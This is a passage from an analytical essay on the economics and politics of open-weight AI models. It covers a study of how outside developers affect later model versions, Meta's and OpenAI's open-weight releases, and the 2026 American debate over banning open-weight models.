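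By this estimate, a hundred extra developers building on a model are associated with a gain of 0.05 in the next version's score. That would be large relative to the average score of about 0.25, but the average model in this part of the data had only 24 such developers, which makes the typical contribution about 0.012. The estimate comes from 62 pairs of models and is only weakly significant. It is still the most direct attempt to measure whether outside use improves the next version, and it suggests a small positive effect.

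Jamison and Yu also found that openness attracts developers to weak models more than to strong ones. The effect of openness on adoption was

6.45 − 14.92 × quality

which is positive for a typical model in their data, reaches zero at a quality of about 0.43, and is negative for the best ones. They suggest that strong models are often too big for people to run themselves, so having the weights is worth less. In their data, openness also declines as models approach the frontier.

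If a company has chosen its level of openness sensibly, the cost of a little more openness should equal its immediate and future benefits combined. Jamison and Yu estimate that the immediate benefits cover less than half of that cost. Only Alibaba showed a clear short-term gain. They conclude that companies publish mainly for the sake of future models and customers.

The "less than half" figure deserves caution. To estimate costs, Jamison and Yu assumed that each developer who adopts a model is worth 2.5 units of immediate benefit, whereas their second step put the value at 0.03. They tried repeating the two steps until the numbers agreed, but the procedure was unstable. The method also assumes that companies choose well, so it counts whatever short-term benefits can't explain as long-term value. Prestige, recruitment or a government subsidy would look the same in these data as learning from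 outsiders. The analysis includes closed models only as background, though they are the main competition.

### Meta's return, and OpenAI's

Meta is the clearest example of a company moving away from open models. It became known for them through Llama, but Llama 4 disappointed people in 2025. That July, Zuckerberg cited the risks of superintelligence and said Meta would have to be careful about what it released (Nolan, 2025). Meta set up a new research group, Superintelligence Labs, and spent heavily on hiring. The group released its first model, Muse Spark, in spring 2026 but kept the weights private. *Life After Llama* describes the model as strong on some health tests but behind in coding and agentic work.

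Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026, when it released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights distilled from Muse Spark. It also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, links the decision to Meta's need to reassure investors and to its models having fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Zuckerberg argued in an accompanying essay that a handful of companies shouldn't control powerful AI. Mozilla's September report mentions an unnamed major American lab that had returned to open weights in the previous six weeks, almost certainly Meta, judging by the dates.

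The promised weights came out on 15 October as Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion weights and activates 42 billion at a time. Meta called it the most capable American open-weight model, but Amazon's Ergo took that position in December. Muse Spark Open can run on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, each with 512 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per weight, the model takes up 816 gigabytes, and the computers have to read about 42 gigabytes for each token. With 1,200 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth, they can produce at most about 28 tokens a second. That is fast enough to use, so access is a little wider than the model's size suggests.

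Meta's choices fit Jamison and Yu's pattern fairly well. It closed its models when it hoped to lead and reopened them when it was behind. It released the small Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a very permissive licence (Hugging Face, 2026), but released the much stronger Muse Spark Open under limited commercial terms. If the pattern holds, a company whose open model took the lead would have the strongest reason to stop publishing its weights.

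OpenAI's gpt-oss shows how a leading developer can release an open model without giving up much. OpenAI released it in two sizes in August 2025, as its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Goldman (2025) observed in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* that the company kept its most valuable technology to itself. In *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), OpenAI presented the release as a way to spread access to AI and tied it to a programme that helps allied countries build AI infrastructure. Such a release gives outsiders plenty to work on, but its maker does not intend to let the open model catch up with its own best one.

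### The American debate over a ban

American policy could also affect who works on open models. On 22 July 2026, a week after K3's launch, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of stealing American technology. By August the government was considering trade block-lists and executive orders aimed at open-weight models, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Why Openness Matters More Than Ever* (2026). Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already asked for help against large-scale distillation.

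Opponents of restrictions included the companies behind Nvidia's July letter. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argued that open-weight systems aren't inherently less secure, and that rules penalising them at home would hand leadership in open models to other countries. Zuckerberg also opposed restricting foreign models, and wanted the government to remove obstacles for American developers so that their open models could be the best in the world. Citizen Digital's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* points out that flexible rules for open models would give Meta an advantage over rivals with closed models.

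According to Mozilla's technology chief, the US government had debated a ban and decided against it by September. Several agencies instead issued a joint advisory about distillation, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States went further.

A ban would have hurt outside contributors more than the models' makers. American companies host Chinese weights and American researchers study them, and many would have had to stop, though copies would still have circulated elsewhere. Moonshot and DeepSeek would have lost customers and some useful testing, but kept their staff, their chips and each other's papers, which have improved their models more than the people who download them have.
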